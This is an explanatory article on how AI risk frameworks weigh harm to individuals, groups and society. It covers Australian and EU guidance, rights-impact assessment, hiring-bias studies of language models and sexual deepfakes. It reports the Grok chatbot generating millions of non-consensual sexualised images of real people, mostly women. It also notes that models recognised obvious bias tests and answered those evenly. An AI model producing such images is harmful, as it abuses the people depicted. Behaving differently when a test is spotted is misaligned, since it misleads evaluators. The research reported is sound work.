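# Human-centred AI safety: how risk frameworks weigh harms to people, groups and society

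## Whom AI can harm, and what makes a risk framework human-centred

Human-centred AI safety is an approach to managing the dangers of AI that puts harm to people ahead of losses to the organisation using it. It covers everyday systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides on loans, as well as the most capable general-purpose models. Governments, standards bodies and companies publish risk frameworks, which are procedures for finding out what could go wrong, judging how bad it would be and deciding what to do about it. These frameworks differ in whose losses they count and whose they put first.

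In September 2024, Australia's government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a set of ten "guardrails" for organisations that use AI. *Risks and harms*, the National AI Centre's chapter in the standard, divides harms into three categories. Harm to people includes infringements of civil liberties and rights, threats to physical or psychological safety, and economic losses, such as missing out on a job because a recruitment tool was biased. Harm to groups and communities is mostly discrimination, and the Centre names women, people with disability and people from multicultural backgrounds. Harm to societal structures affects shared goods such as democratic participation and access to education. Examples include misinformation that undermines an election and educational algorithms that widen the digital divide.

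The categories of harm to people, groups and society describe the level at which harm is counted more than the kind of event. A recruitment tool that marks down women deprives one applicant of a job and women in general of a fair chance at that employer. An assessor who classifies the tool at only one level will miss part of the harm.

Organisations usually track risks to themselves rather than to people. The Centre sorts these into commercial losses (from a system that performs badly or comes under attack), reputational damage, and regulatory breaches that bring fines or restrictions. Harm to people figures only as a cause of these, as when mistreated customers leave, talk to a newspaper or bring in a regulator. If the harm has no such consequence for the organisation, it stays off the risk register.

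An invented case shows how much the two views can differ. A city uses a computer model to score its 100,000 benefit claimants for suspected fraud, and it suspends payments to 5,000 of them, 4,000 of whom did nothing wrong. Members of a minority group make up 10,000 of the claimants and 2,000 of the 4,000 people wrongly suspended.

The 4,000 people whose payments are wrongly stopped each lose income they may need for rent or food, and have to answer an accusation of cheating. The minority makes up a tenth of claimants but bears half of the mistakes, so its members have reason to think that claiming a benefit is more dangerous for them than for their neighbours. If officials cannot explain the scores and appeals take months, the city is also punishing people before anyone has proved anything, which should worry even residents who have never claimed a benefit. The city's accounts show a saving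 as soon as 5,000 payments stop, but they don't record whether each payment was stopped rightly. If the payments are of similar size, four fifths of that saving is money the city owed to claimants. Claimants cannot switch to another city council, and unless enough of them appeal, sue or find a journalist, the commercial, reputational and regulatory risks to the city all appear low.

On 21 October 2025 the Australian government published a successor to the standard, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). It replaces the ten guardrails with six practices and addresses developers of AI as well as the organisations that use it. It keeps the three-part scheme almost word for word, along with the contrast to commercial, reputational and regulatory risk. It adds "job augmentation" to the economic harms and refers to AI systems that "generate and spread" misinformation, where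 the standard referred only to spreading it.

The successor to the National AI Centre's *The 10 guardrails* drops one rule. Under the second guardrail, an organisation should not let the benefits it expects from AI hide the harm that AI might do. The successor does include an instruction to evaluate the consequence of *not* deploying a system alongside the risks of deploying it. This can protect people, for instance where patients would otherwise go without a good diagnostic tool. But it also lets the city count forgone savings as a consequence of not deploying, without the rule that might have kept those savings from hiding harm.

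The National AI Centre's pages differ in how much of the scheme they include. The shorter *Foundations* edition of its *Guidance for AI adoption*, for organisations that are new to AI or use it in low-risk ways, leaves out the three levels. It includes a stakeholder impact assessment, in which organisations list the groups a system may affect and how it may affect them, with particular attention to vulnerable people. *Know the risks*, an introductory web page, lists bias and privacy alongside security, legal compliance and reputation, but does not mention harm to society. The Centre directs organisations with high-risk uses, which would include the city, to the full guidance. All of this guidance is voluntary. The Centre cites the Responsible AI Index, a survey from August 2025 in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but 29% had put the relevant practices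 in place.

### Hazard, risk and harm

The guidance has a long glossary that defines risk but not harm or hazard. Readers need to distinguish the three terms to understand any risk framework.

A harm is a wrongful setback to an interest of a person, a group or society. An interest is anything they have a real stake in, such as income, health or a fair hearing. Breaching a right is also a harm. Some researchers use a wider definition. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) defines a harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests", whether or not anyone wronged them. The 1,000 claimants whom the city had good reason to suspend also lose money, so they are harmed under the wider definition but not under the narrower one.

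A hazard comes earlier in the chain. Safety engineers define it as a potential source of harm, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers of advanced AI should argue that their systems are safe, gives the same definition. In the city's case, the hazard is a score that cannot tell an innocent irregularity from fraud. It exists as soon as the developers finish the model, even if the city never switches it on.

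Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This is in substance the definition in the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*. For a claimant drawn at random, the probability of a wrongful suspension is 4%, and the severity is how badly losing the payment would affect that person. Once the payments have stopped, the 4,000 wrongful suspensions are harms and no longer risks. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, uses a looser formula in which the consequences can be good as well as bad. Under this formula, which the Australian glossary also uses, an official could include expected savings in the same calculation as expected hardship.

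Two further terms, provider and deployer, describe who has to act. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the city buys its scoring model, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer. If the city's own staff build the model, the city is both. The Australian documents use "developer" where the European law uses "provider", and the definitions differ slightly. The claimants are neither providers nor deployers, and they may never see the software used to make decisions about them.

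Published texts confuse "hazard", "harm" and "risk" with one another. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) collects several cases. A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe is a hazard and hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for the 2025 Paris summit on AI, makes the opposite mistake by citing *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) as a taxonomy of hazards. Pownall founded AIAAIC, the group behind that taxonomy, so he is an interested party, but he is right about the mistake. "Risk" tends to be used as a label for everything. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a table of ethics risks has rows called "information hazards", "misinformation harms" and "malicious use", which are respectively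 a source of harm, a harm and a type of conduct.

Pownall and Kanayama argue that talk of risk lets companies present damage that is already happening as speculative, and they suspect companies of doing this on purpose. They show no company doing so deliberately, and their definition of risks as impacts that "will occur" is inaccurate, since a risk may never happen. But their practical concern is valid whatever the motive. An official who records the 4,000 wrongful suspensions as a risk will plan to have fewer next year, but may overlook the need to repay the people affected unless the suspensions are also recorded as harms.

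Distinguishing hazards from harm also helps prevent people from reading too much into a safety test. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on how often their answers contain hazardous content. According to its documentation, its list of hazards is not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. A chatbot with a good grade gave few hazardous answers in the test, but how many people its answers will hurt depends on who uses it and for what.

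### The risk-management cycle

Most frameworks share a routine that safety engineers and auditors used long before AI: identify the risks, assess them, treat them, monitor the result, and start again. (ISO, the international standards body, counts identification as part of assessment.) Whether the routine favours people over organisations depends on what the assessor puts into it.

To identify risks, an assessor looks for hazards, the events that could set them off and the consequences that would follow. The Australian guidance supplies screening questions for this step, including whether the system produces a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on an individual, whether any harm would be difficult to contest, and whether the system decides without meaningful human oversight. For the benefits score, the answer to the first question is yes, and the answers to the other two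 may well be yes too. The guidance also warns of the delay between a failure and its discovery. In the city that delay could be long, because nobody can tell a wrongful suspension from a rightful one without checking the file.

Risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk and compares the result with criteria that the organisation has already set. In the Australian glossary, the Centre explains that a *risk* assessment stresses financial, reputational and legal consequences for the organisation, while an *impact* assessment looks directly at affected people and society, usually without detailed probabilities. An organisation can therefore carry out a standard risk assessment that hardly considers the claimants. To address this, the guidance tells assessors to draw on the stakeholder impact assessment when they estimate the severity and likelihood of harm, and its claim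 to be human-centred depends heavily on that link between the two documents.

The city has four options for treating the risk. It could avoid the risk by leaving the model switched off, or reduce it by having a caseworker check each file before a payment stops. It could also transfer the risk, say through a contract that makes the vendor pay for errors, or accept it as it stands. Such a contract transfers only the city's financial risk, and the claimant would still have no money on the day the rent is due. After treatment, the assessor estimates the risk again, because some of it nearly always remains. NIST notes that this residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities.

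Monitoring then covers incidents and complaints, and the assessor repeats the whole assessment at regular intervals or whenever the system, its use or the known risks change. For the city, the obvious figure to watch is the share of suspensions that turn out to be wrong. Its finance department already has a figure for monthly savings, but that would not show these errors.

The weak point is the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. That makes sense for a firm risking its own capital, but in the benefits case the objectives are the city's and the claimants bear most of the risk. The old Australian standard nevertheless based the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk on the organisation's tolerance, together with the likely harm to users and the organisation's own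 AI policy. Under its successor, the criteria should include the significance and likelihood of harm to affected stakeholders. The new guidance also allows regulators or stakeholders to define criteria but does not require it, so a city that follows the guidance in full can still decide for itself how many wrongful suspensions are tolerable.

### Two meanings of "human-centred"

"Human-centred" is best read as requiring a risk framework to list harm to people in its own right, even when it costs the organisation nothing, and to give that harm priority over the organisation's losses. Many frameworks meet only the first requirement. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* defines safety as causing no harm to people, organisations, wider social institutions or the environment, but does not rank the four. NIST's list of those who can suffer harm also places organisations alongside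 individuals and communities. The Australian standard goes further, since it "prioritises safety and the mitigation of harms and risks to people and their rights". Even so, the three-part scheme does not rank its own levels or provide a method for weighing a large saving against a few thousand months of severe hardship.

The other use of the term comes from design. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces it to the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers built machines for experts and a movement for human-centred design began to study what ordinary users needed. Applied to AI, the approach favours systems that strengthen human abilities over those that replace them, and keeps people in charge. Its adherents disagree about whether an AI system may be a "teammate" or should remain a tool, because critics fear that talk of teams will erode human control.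 Xu argues that people must keep the leading role and the final authority in either case. A sister guide to Government Communications' *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, also from the UK, uses the term more broadly still, describing a "human-centred approach to scaling AI tools", which means introducing software across an organisation.

The two main senses overlap. Xu wants AI to safeguard dignity and benefit society, and the Australian guidance lists both the protection of people and human-centred design under a single heading. But the design tradition developed around the user, and the user of the benefits score is a caseworker. NIST notes that the communities a system may harm are not always its direct users, and the claimants here do not use the score at all. Suppose the city gives its caseworkers a clear screen, a reason for every score and a button to overrule it. This design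 serves the caseworkers well and leaves them in control. But if they have ninety seconds per file and a savings target, they will approve most of the model's recommendations, and thousands of people who did nothing wrong will still lose their payments. A program that automatically restored a payment whenever the city missed its deadline for proving fraud would make claimants much safer, even though it would give caseworkers less control.

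## Harm to a person and interference with a right

An AI system can harm a person by causing damage, violating a right, or both. Damage is a loss such as missing money, an injury or distress. An interference with a right is any restriction of it, lawful or not, and a violation is an interference that the law does not justify. A violation is a harm even if it causes no damage.

The European Union's main list of rights is the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 52(1) of the Charter contains the test that separates a justified interference from a violation. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a series of questions. Does the interference have a clear basis in published rules? Does it serve a legitimate aim? Is it proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim and the burden on people is not excessive? If the answer to any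 of these is no, the interference is a violation.

Suppose the city with the fraud score is in the EU. Scoring all 100,000 claimants interferes with the data protection rights of every one of them, including the 95,000 whose payments continue. The 1,000 people the city rightly suspends also lose money, but it does not violate their rights if it has a legal basis and gives them a fair hearing. The 4,000 it wrongly suspends suffer damage and probably a violation of their rights too, because the city could catch fraud by milder means than stopping payments before checking.

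### When damage and violation come apart

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, cite the case of a man who learned that the Austrian postal company had attributed to him an affinity with a political party. He reported great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. Nobody established any harm beyond these passing feelings. If he had never found out, he would have felt nothing, but the company would still have held a guess about his politics. Under a test that looks only for damage, a company therefore fares better the more thoroughly it hides its profiling.

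In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must also show damage. Malgieri and Santos note that the court requires no minimum severity and accepts that even the fear of someone misusing leaked data can be damage. This narrows the difference between suffering damage and having a right violated, but does not remove it, because a person has to know about a leak to fear its consequences.

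Take one of the 4,000, a mother whose payment of €800 a month stops for five months before the city admits its mistake and sends her the missing €4,000. She has all the money she was owed, but the city left her without income because of a score, and she had to prove her innocence to get it back. Repayment repairs most of the damage, but it does not make the suspension lawful.

How quickly an organisation corrects a mistake can still affect whether it violates a right. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) gives the example of a passenger at automated passport control. Refusing the passenger another system or a human check may limit free movement and the right to non-discrimination, and if nobody resolves the problem, the limitation becomes a violation. By the same reasoning, a city that reverses a mistaken suspension within a day has a better defence than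 one that takes five months, provided it had a legal basis for suspending anyone.

### What a "risk to a right" could mean

Risk comes in degrees, whereas lawyers usually treat a right as either respected or violated. A claimant can have a 4% chance of losing her payment, but it is not obvious what a 4% risk to her right would mean. The question became pressing when the GDPR required organisations to assess "risks to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". Before the law took effect, van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit warned that merging risk and rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways.

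The phrase could refer to the probability of damage. Gellert reads it as the risk of breaking data protection principles. On that reading, if the city has no legal basis for its scoring, the probability of a breach is 100% for every claimant, suspended or not. Malgieri and Santos draw another meaning from the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who stress uncertainty about whether a court would find a violation. This risk can shrink when judges clarify the law, even if the city changes nothing.

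These readings reflect two general approaches. A harm-based approach looks for damage and estimates how likely and how bad it will be. This makes an assessment predictable, because the assessor can take a list of recognised losses from statutes and judgments, set aside mere nuisances, and work out how often each loss will occur. The city could estimate late fees and unpaid rent this way. But the method works best for money and for health, where doctors can grade injuries. It tends to leave out privacy, free expression and rights that communities hold together, and a particular loss is often hard to trace to a particular act of surveillance. Malgieri and Santos also object in principle that rights are boundaries protecting human dignity, and someone can cross them without causing damage.

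A rights-based approach looks for a violation of a right and doesn't require proof of damage. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt defends it on the ground that fundamental rights law already works this way. It covers both the secret profile and the repaid suspension. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish minor violations from severe ones, although under EU law organisations are expected to assess how severe and how likely the effects on rights are. It also depends on knowing what a court would decide, which may stay unclear for years when a technology is new. Yeung and Bygrave recommend precaution in the meantime, but legal doubt is a poor guide to severity. The city may be certain that a missing entry in its records is unlawful and unsure whether its scoring is, even though the scoring affects people far more.

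### Interference as a matter of degree

Malgieri and Santos keep the rights-based approach but measure interferences instead of violations. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there is more serious, filming them in their living room through an open window is worse still, and filming them on the toilet is among the worst interferences. European judges already assess interferences by their seriousness. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about communications data, the Court of Justice held that deciding whether a state may restrict a right involves "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

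The article proposes three sets of parameters for severity. It leaves likelihood aside, on the grounds that an assessor must know what might happen before estimating how likely it is.

| What the assessor judges | Parameters |
|---|---|
| The breach of law (objective) | How the law itself ranks the breach, including duties of care and the size of fines; reversibility; duration and frequency; number of people and places involved; number of separate rules broken |
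| How people see the breach (subjective) | The view of society at large; the view of affected groups; the view of the affected individual |
| Effects on people's lives | Money; time; number of people affected, directly or indirectly; reversibility; physical health, mental well-being, lost opportunities and social standing |

The assessor rates each parameter low, medium or high and then judges the case as a whole, without a formula. The assessor does not consider whether the organisation acted on purpose, because intent may justify a bigger fine but does not change how severe the interference is.

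For the mother with the five-month suspension, the breach of law rates high on duty of care because she depends on a public authority that has much more power than she does. Five months is also a long time to go without rent money. If the city also gave her no hearing and its model discriminated against her minority group, it broke separate rules with separate purposes, and the assessor should count each breach. Malgieri and Santos warn against counting breaches separately when several articles merely repeat one duty.

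On the subjective side, she may feel humiliated and unjustly treated, and other members of the minority may consider the suspension more serious than outsiders do because they have faced such suspicion before. Society's view is harder to weigh. If most residents want the city to be tough on fraud, a survey could show that they consider a few wrongful suspensions trivial. The article acknowledges that prejudice can distort public opinion, and it quotes the Danish Institute for Human Rights' advice that the perceptions of affected people should inform an assessment without deciding it. That advice should also apply to the majority's perceptions, since rights are most useful to people the majority cares little about.

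Her financial loss rates low once the €4,000 arrives, unless she had to borrow at high interest. She cannot recover the hours she spent on appeals. Reversibility depends on what happened in the meantime. The city can return her money, but probably not the flat she lost because she could not pay the rent. An assessor who considered only the money would put her near the bottom of the list.

The scheme is a clear improvement on assessment methods that define severity as "gravity" or "intensity", which are only synonyms. According to *New article*, a notice from Malgieri's own university, Leiden, the digital rights organisations ECNL and AlgorithmWatch already refer to the scheme in their assessment models. But it lists reversibility, duration and the number of people under both the breach and its effects, so a careless assessor could count the same fact twice. It also starts from a breach of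 an existing rule, so an assessment may miss a severe interference that no specific rule yet covers.

The article also puts violation at the severe end of the spectrum, although severity and justification are separate questions. A prison sentence after a fair trial interferes severely with liberty but is lawful, while an office that keeps a harmless note about someone without any legal basis commits a minor violation. Sekwenz and colleagues, including Malgieri himself, handle this better in their toolkit for large online platforms. The assessor establishes that there is an interference, considers whether the law justifies it, and separately records its severity, scope, duration and reversibility.

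### The wording of three EU laws

EU legislators have not settled on one concept. The GDPR refers to "risks to the rights and freedoms of natural persons", but recital 75, part of the law's explanatory preamble, ties those risks to "physical, material or non-material damage". Its examples include financial loss, which is damage; discrimination, which is a violation; and loss of control over one's data, which may be neither. The last example gives an assessor some basis for counting secret profiling, but the wording otherwise has no obvious place for an interference that causes no damage. In practice, assessments under the GDPR also neglect rights other than data protection. Mantelero (2026) makes this complaint in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for EU-funded researchers that is not official EU guidance, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method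 flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closest to the idea of interference. The largest platforms and search engines must assess actual or foreseeable "negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights", and nobody has to show damage. But the Act lacks a method for this assessment, and Sekwenz and colleagues point out that it doesn't say which rights to put first or what evidence would show an effect on them. The word "exercise" also fits some rights poorly. People exercise free speech when they post a comment, but someone who doesn't know that a platform is profiling him is not obviously exercising a right.

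The AI Act of 2024 switches between harm and impact on rights. It defines risk in terms of *harm*, and a system on its high-risk list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights" of people. The assessment that Article 27 will require of certain deployers concerns the "impact on fundamental rights", but the list of what it must contain includes "specific risks of harm", as Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) show in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*. The Act does not define harm. A city that takes the word to mean damage could therefore write only that wrongful suspensions are temporary and that it repays them in full. Lasek-Markey and Hogan add that the Act identifies 23 Charter rights, although AI could affect every substantive right in the Charter.

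A standard questionnaire could clear up this ambiguity. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a draft that the European Commission published on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments on until 15 January 2027. The draft follows the structure of Article 27, so deployers will face the same ambiguity unless its questions or the accompanying notice explain what harm includes.

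### The dispute over measurement

Some human rights scholars think that measuring interferences distorts rights, because assessors tend to measure whatever has a unit, and many rights have none. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that money suits the right to property but not freedom of expression or the rule of law. In its 2021 study of the AI Act's likely effects, the Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the impact on fundamental rights. Courts do award money for violations. In *Bindl*, the Commission had to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum was for one person and one transfer, and an official who treated it as the value of data protection could conclude that the benefits of violating the right outweigh the harm.

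Measuring risk also gives power to whoever does it. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing a method that makes a system look safer than it is. For the same model, the city could report that any one claimant has a 96% chance of *not* being wrongly suspended, which sounds reassuring, or that the city is practically certain to suspend thousands of innocent people. An organisation could even avoid collecting data on mistakes and then put their probability at zero because it has observed none.

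Another worry is that honest assessors may disagree. Sekwenz and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, complete their toolkit in different roles, using a case about AI-generated sexualised images of people who had not consented. The "auditor" found no infringement of consumer protection, while the "campaign group" found a serious one. The platform's "compliance team" rated financial loss higher than the "regulator" or the "auditor" did, apparently because it counted the platform's own losses. As Sekwenz and colleagues make clear, a model's role-play is not evidence of how people would rate the case. But the confusion over financial loss is easy to imagine in a real company, and a form that required assessors to state whose loss they were rating would prevent it.

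The reply to all these objections is that organisations have to set priorities anyway. If the city has one team of caseworkers and classes both 4,000 wrongful suspensions and a late entry in its processing records simply as "violations", the team has no reason to start with the suspensions. Somebody will still choose an order, and without stated criteria they may choose it by which mistake is cheapest to fix or most likely to reach the newspapers. Judges also have to make comparisons, because proportionality requires them to weigh how serious an interference is against the reason for it.

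Interferences can be compared without putting a price or even a number on them. Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking them by severity first, based partly on which rights prevail when courts weigh one against another, and only then considering probability. This would stop an organisation from dismissing a grave interference just because it is unlikely. However, court rulings are an unreliable basis for a general ranking, since a judge who puts privacy ahead of business freedom in one case may do the opposite when the facts are different.

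Mantelero takes a middle position. As Rijo describes the method, an assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and never converts the ratings into numbers or averages them across rights. Six low ratings therefore cannot offset a very high one for equal treatment. The method does not settle what the city should do when one project rates very high on privacy and another very high on equal treatment. Officials will have to make that decision themselves and explain it to the people affected, which a total score would not have required.

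## Harm to groups and communities

Group harm is harm that falls on people because they share a characteristic or belong to a community, and what it consists of depends on the kind of group. Nobody can detect unequal treatment from one claimant's file. The mother who went five months without her payment can show that the city was wrong about her, but she needs figures about other claimants to show that it makes this mistake more often with people like her.

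### Three kinds of group

Members of a protected group share a characteristic listed in discrimination law, such as sex or ethnicity. Most of the harm to these groups falls on individual members, like the 2,000 minority claimants who wrongly lose their income. Some of it reaches people whose benefits the city never suspended. A woman from the minority who hears about the suspensions may not dare to claim a benefit she is entitled to, and her neighbours may conclude that people like her cheat. An assessor could in principle add up these losses person by person, but the total would leave out how the group was treated compared with everyone else. If the city made the same mistake equally often with all its residents, each of the 2,000 would lose just as much money but would have no complaint of discrimination.

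Algorithmic groups, a term from *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022), are groups that exist because a computer has sorted people. Some have ordinary names, such as dog owners, gamblers or single parents. Others consist of people whose clicks or mouse movements fit a pattern that no human could interpret. For example, a city's fraud score might rise for claimants who fill in the online form after midnight and pause at certain questions. These people have never met and don't know that they have anything in common, so they cannot complain together. The harm to them is mostly the sum of their separate losses, but they also lose some control over how others see them, because their scores depend on how strangers behave. Fraud by a few night-time applicants would put the rest under suspicion.

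Privacy law offers limited help because it mainly protects identifiable individuals, and an organisation can target people who fit a pattern without knowing their names. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that such targeting can reduce people's autonomy and their control over their social identity even while they stay anonymous, and proposes a privacy right for groups. It is unclear who would exercise that right for people who don't know they are members. A right against every inference about a group would also go too far, since it would cover the finding that smoking causes cancer, which applies to millions of smokers who never took part in a study. A narrower right to challenge harmful decisions based on such inferences is easier to defend.

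A community with shared institutions, such as an Indigenous people with its own council, can have interests as a body and appoint someone to speak for it. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, believing it was for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The harm to the tribe was more than the sum of the harms to its members. Even if every donor had agreed to every study, the tribe could still have objected, because the findings also described members who gave no blood. The same problem arises when a company trains an AI model on a people's DNA or on recordings of its language.

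The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, respond to such cases. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control means that a people decides through its own institutions, such as a council, who may use data about it. Critics can object that a council doesn't always speak for its members. Requiring the member's consent as well as the council's would protect someone who wants to keep her data out of a project the council supports, but it would not help a sick member who wants research that the council refuses.

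Communities can also suffer harm unrelated to data about them. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* gives the example of data centres that deplete local energy and water.

### Exposure and disparity

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, publishes a voluntary method called HUDERIA for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) defines a group's level of exposure as the proportion of its members whom a system adversely affects. Its own example is that people of low socio-economic status may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. In the city, exposure to wrongful suspension looks like this:

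| Group | Claimants | Wrongly suspended | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 2,000 | 2.2% |
| All claimants | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4% |

Minority claimants are nine times as likely as others to lose their payments wrongly, a gap of 17.8 percentage points. The gap matters as well as the ratio, because rates of 0.09% and 0.01% would also differ ninefold but would affect very few people. If the minority's rate had been the same as everyone else's, the city would have wrongly suspended about 222 minority claimants instead of 2,000, so the disparity accounts for nearly 1,780 suspensions. An official who only counted people might miss this and conclude that the score was even-handed, because there were 2,000 mistakes in each group. The overall figure of 4% also hides the disparity, because minority claimants make up only a tenth of the people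 it averages.

The city can make this calculation only if it knows which claimants belong to the minority. Refusing to collect data on ethnicity protects privacy, but it also hides the disparity. Equal rates of wrongful suspension aren't enough, because the city could equalise them without helping anyone, by wrongly suspending another 16,000 people from the majority.

Errors can also harm some groups more than others when error rates are equal. Suppose the city improves its score until it wrongly suspends 2% of each group, which is 200 minority members and 1,800 others. If half of the minority but a tenth of the others have no savings, 100 minority members and 180 others cannot pay their rent. That is 1% of the minority and 0.2% of everyone else, so serious hardship is five times as common in the minority. Assessors using HUDERIA therefore consider which groups would suffer a harm most acutely,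 and how much effort members of different groups would need to recover from it.

### Language models in hiring

Researchers often test hiring software with applications that are identical except for the candidate's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave each of fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the US. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and the model decided whether each should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, made the same decision about both candidates in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it picked only the White candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times. Its interview rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for White candidates, a wider gap than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment at 108 large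 US companies.

None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although the evidence for two of them is weak. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference in this direction is no fairer to a candidate who loses an interview because of it.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first seemed to help a candidate at least as much as any demographic characteristic. The models nearly always recognised an obvious bias test and ranked identical applications as equal, so the researchers hid the test among applications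 of varying quality. They caution that their results do not certify any system as fair. Names are a weak signal, and a model might still react to dialect or a photograph. The lending and triage rankings were also too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

Pay can show a different pattern from interviews. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills the same. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for every version, acting as either a recruiter or a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men than for women, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On a salary of €40,000, that would be roughly €400 to €1,100 a year.

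Part of this gap came from wording. The men's versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the women's used adjectives like "empathetic", because real descriptions often differ in this way. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert.

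The evidence no longer supports a general claim that language models give lower scores to women and Black applicants. A model may favour women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them, so an employer needs to test the specific model it uses on the specific decision it is making. None of these three studies followed real applicants. Even a small bias could affect many people if many employers bought the same software.

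### Sexual deepfakes

The evidence of group harm is much stronger for sexual deepfakes, which are AI-generated sexual images of real people who have not consented. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at about 3 million, including images of men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, found that 65% were sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made.

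*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image. Around 3% resulted in a non-consensual sexual image of a real person. Of the people targeted, 80.9% appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. The fall from 65% to 3% does not measure an improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition and could not load some images, which X or the users may have deleted.

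The tools show the same imbalance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of the more than 2,000 models it analysed in detail, 96% targeted women.

These figures are shares of images, targets or tools. Calculating exposure also requires the size of the whole group. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. He found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. Among the women, ministers and party leaders were more exposed than junior members.

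"Associated with" is a broad category, however. In a similar search for members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, counted 46 women (about 17%) and four men. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Many of the others were named on a page that showed their portrait and linked to an app that removes clothes from photographs, or appeared only in old search results. Counting only images still online lowers the share of women to about 3%. The wider count is still useful as a measure of hazard, since the pages that link to the app make it easy to produce an image.

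In some surveys, men report AI-generated image-based abuse more often than women. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the US, led by RMIT University in Australia, in which 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women said they had experienced such abuse since turning 18. An earlier survey cited in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) also found higher rates of deepfake abuse among men. These results can be consistent with the image counts. The RMIT survey included threats to release an image, which counts of images on public websites would miss. It also counted victims rather than images, and one woman may appear in hundreds of images. In addition, people can only report abuse they know about.

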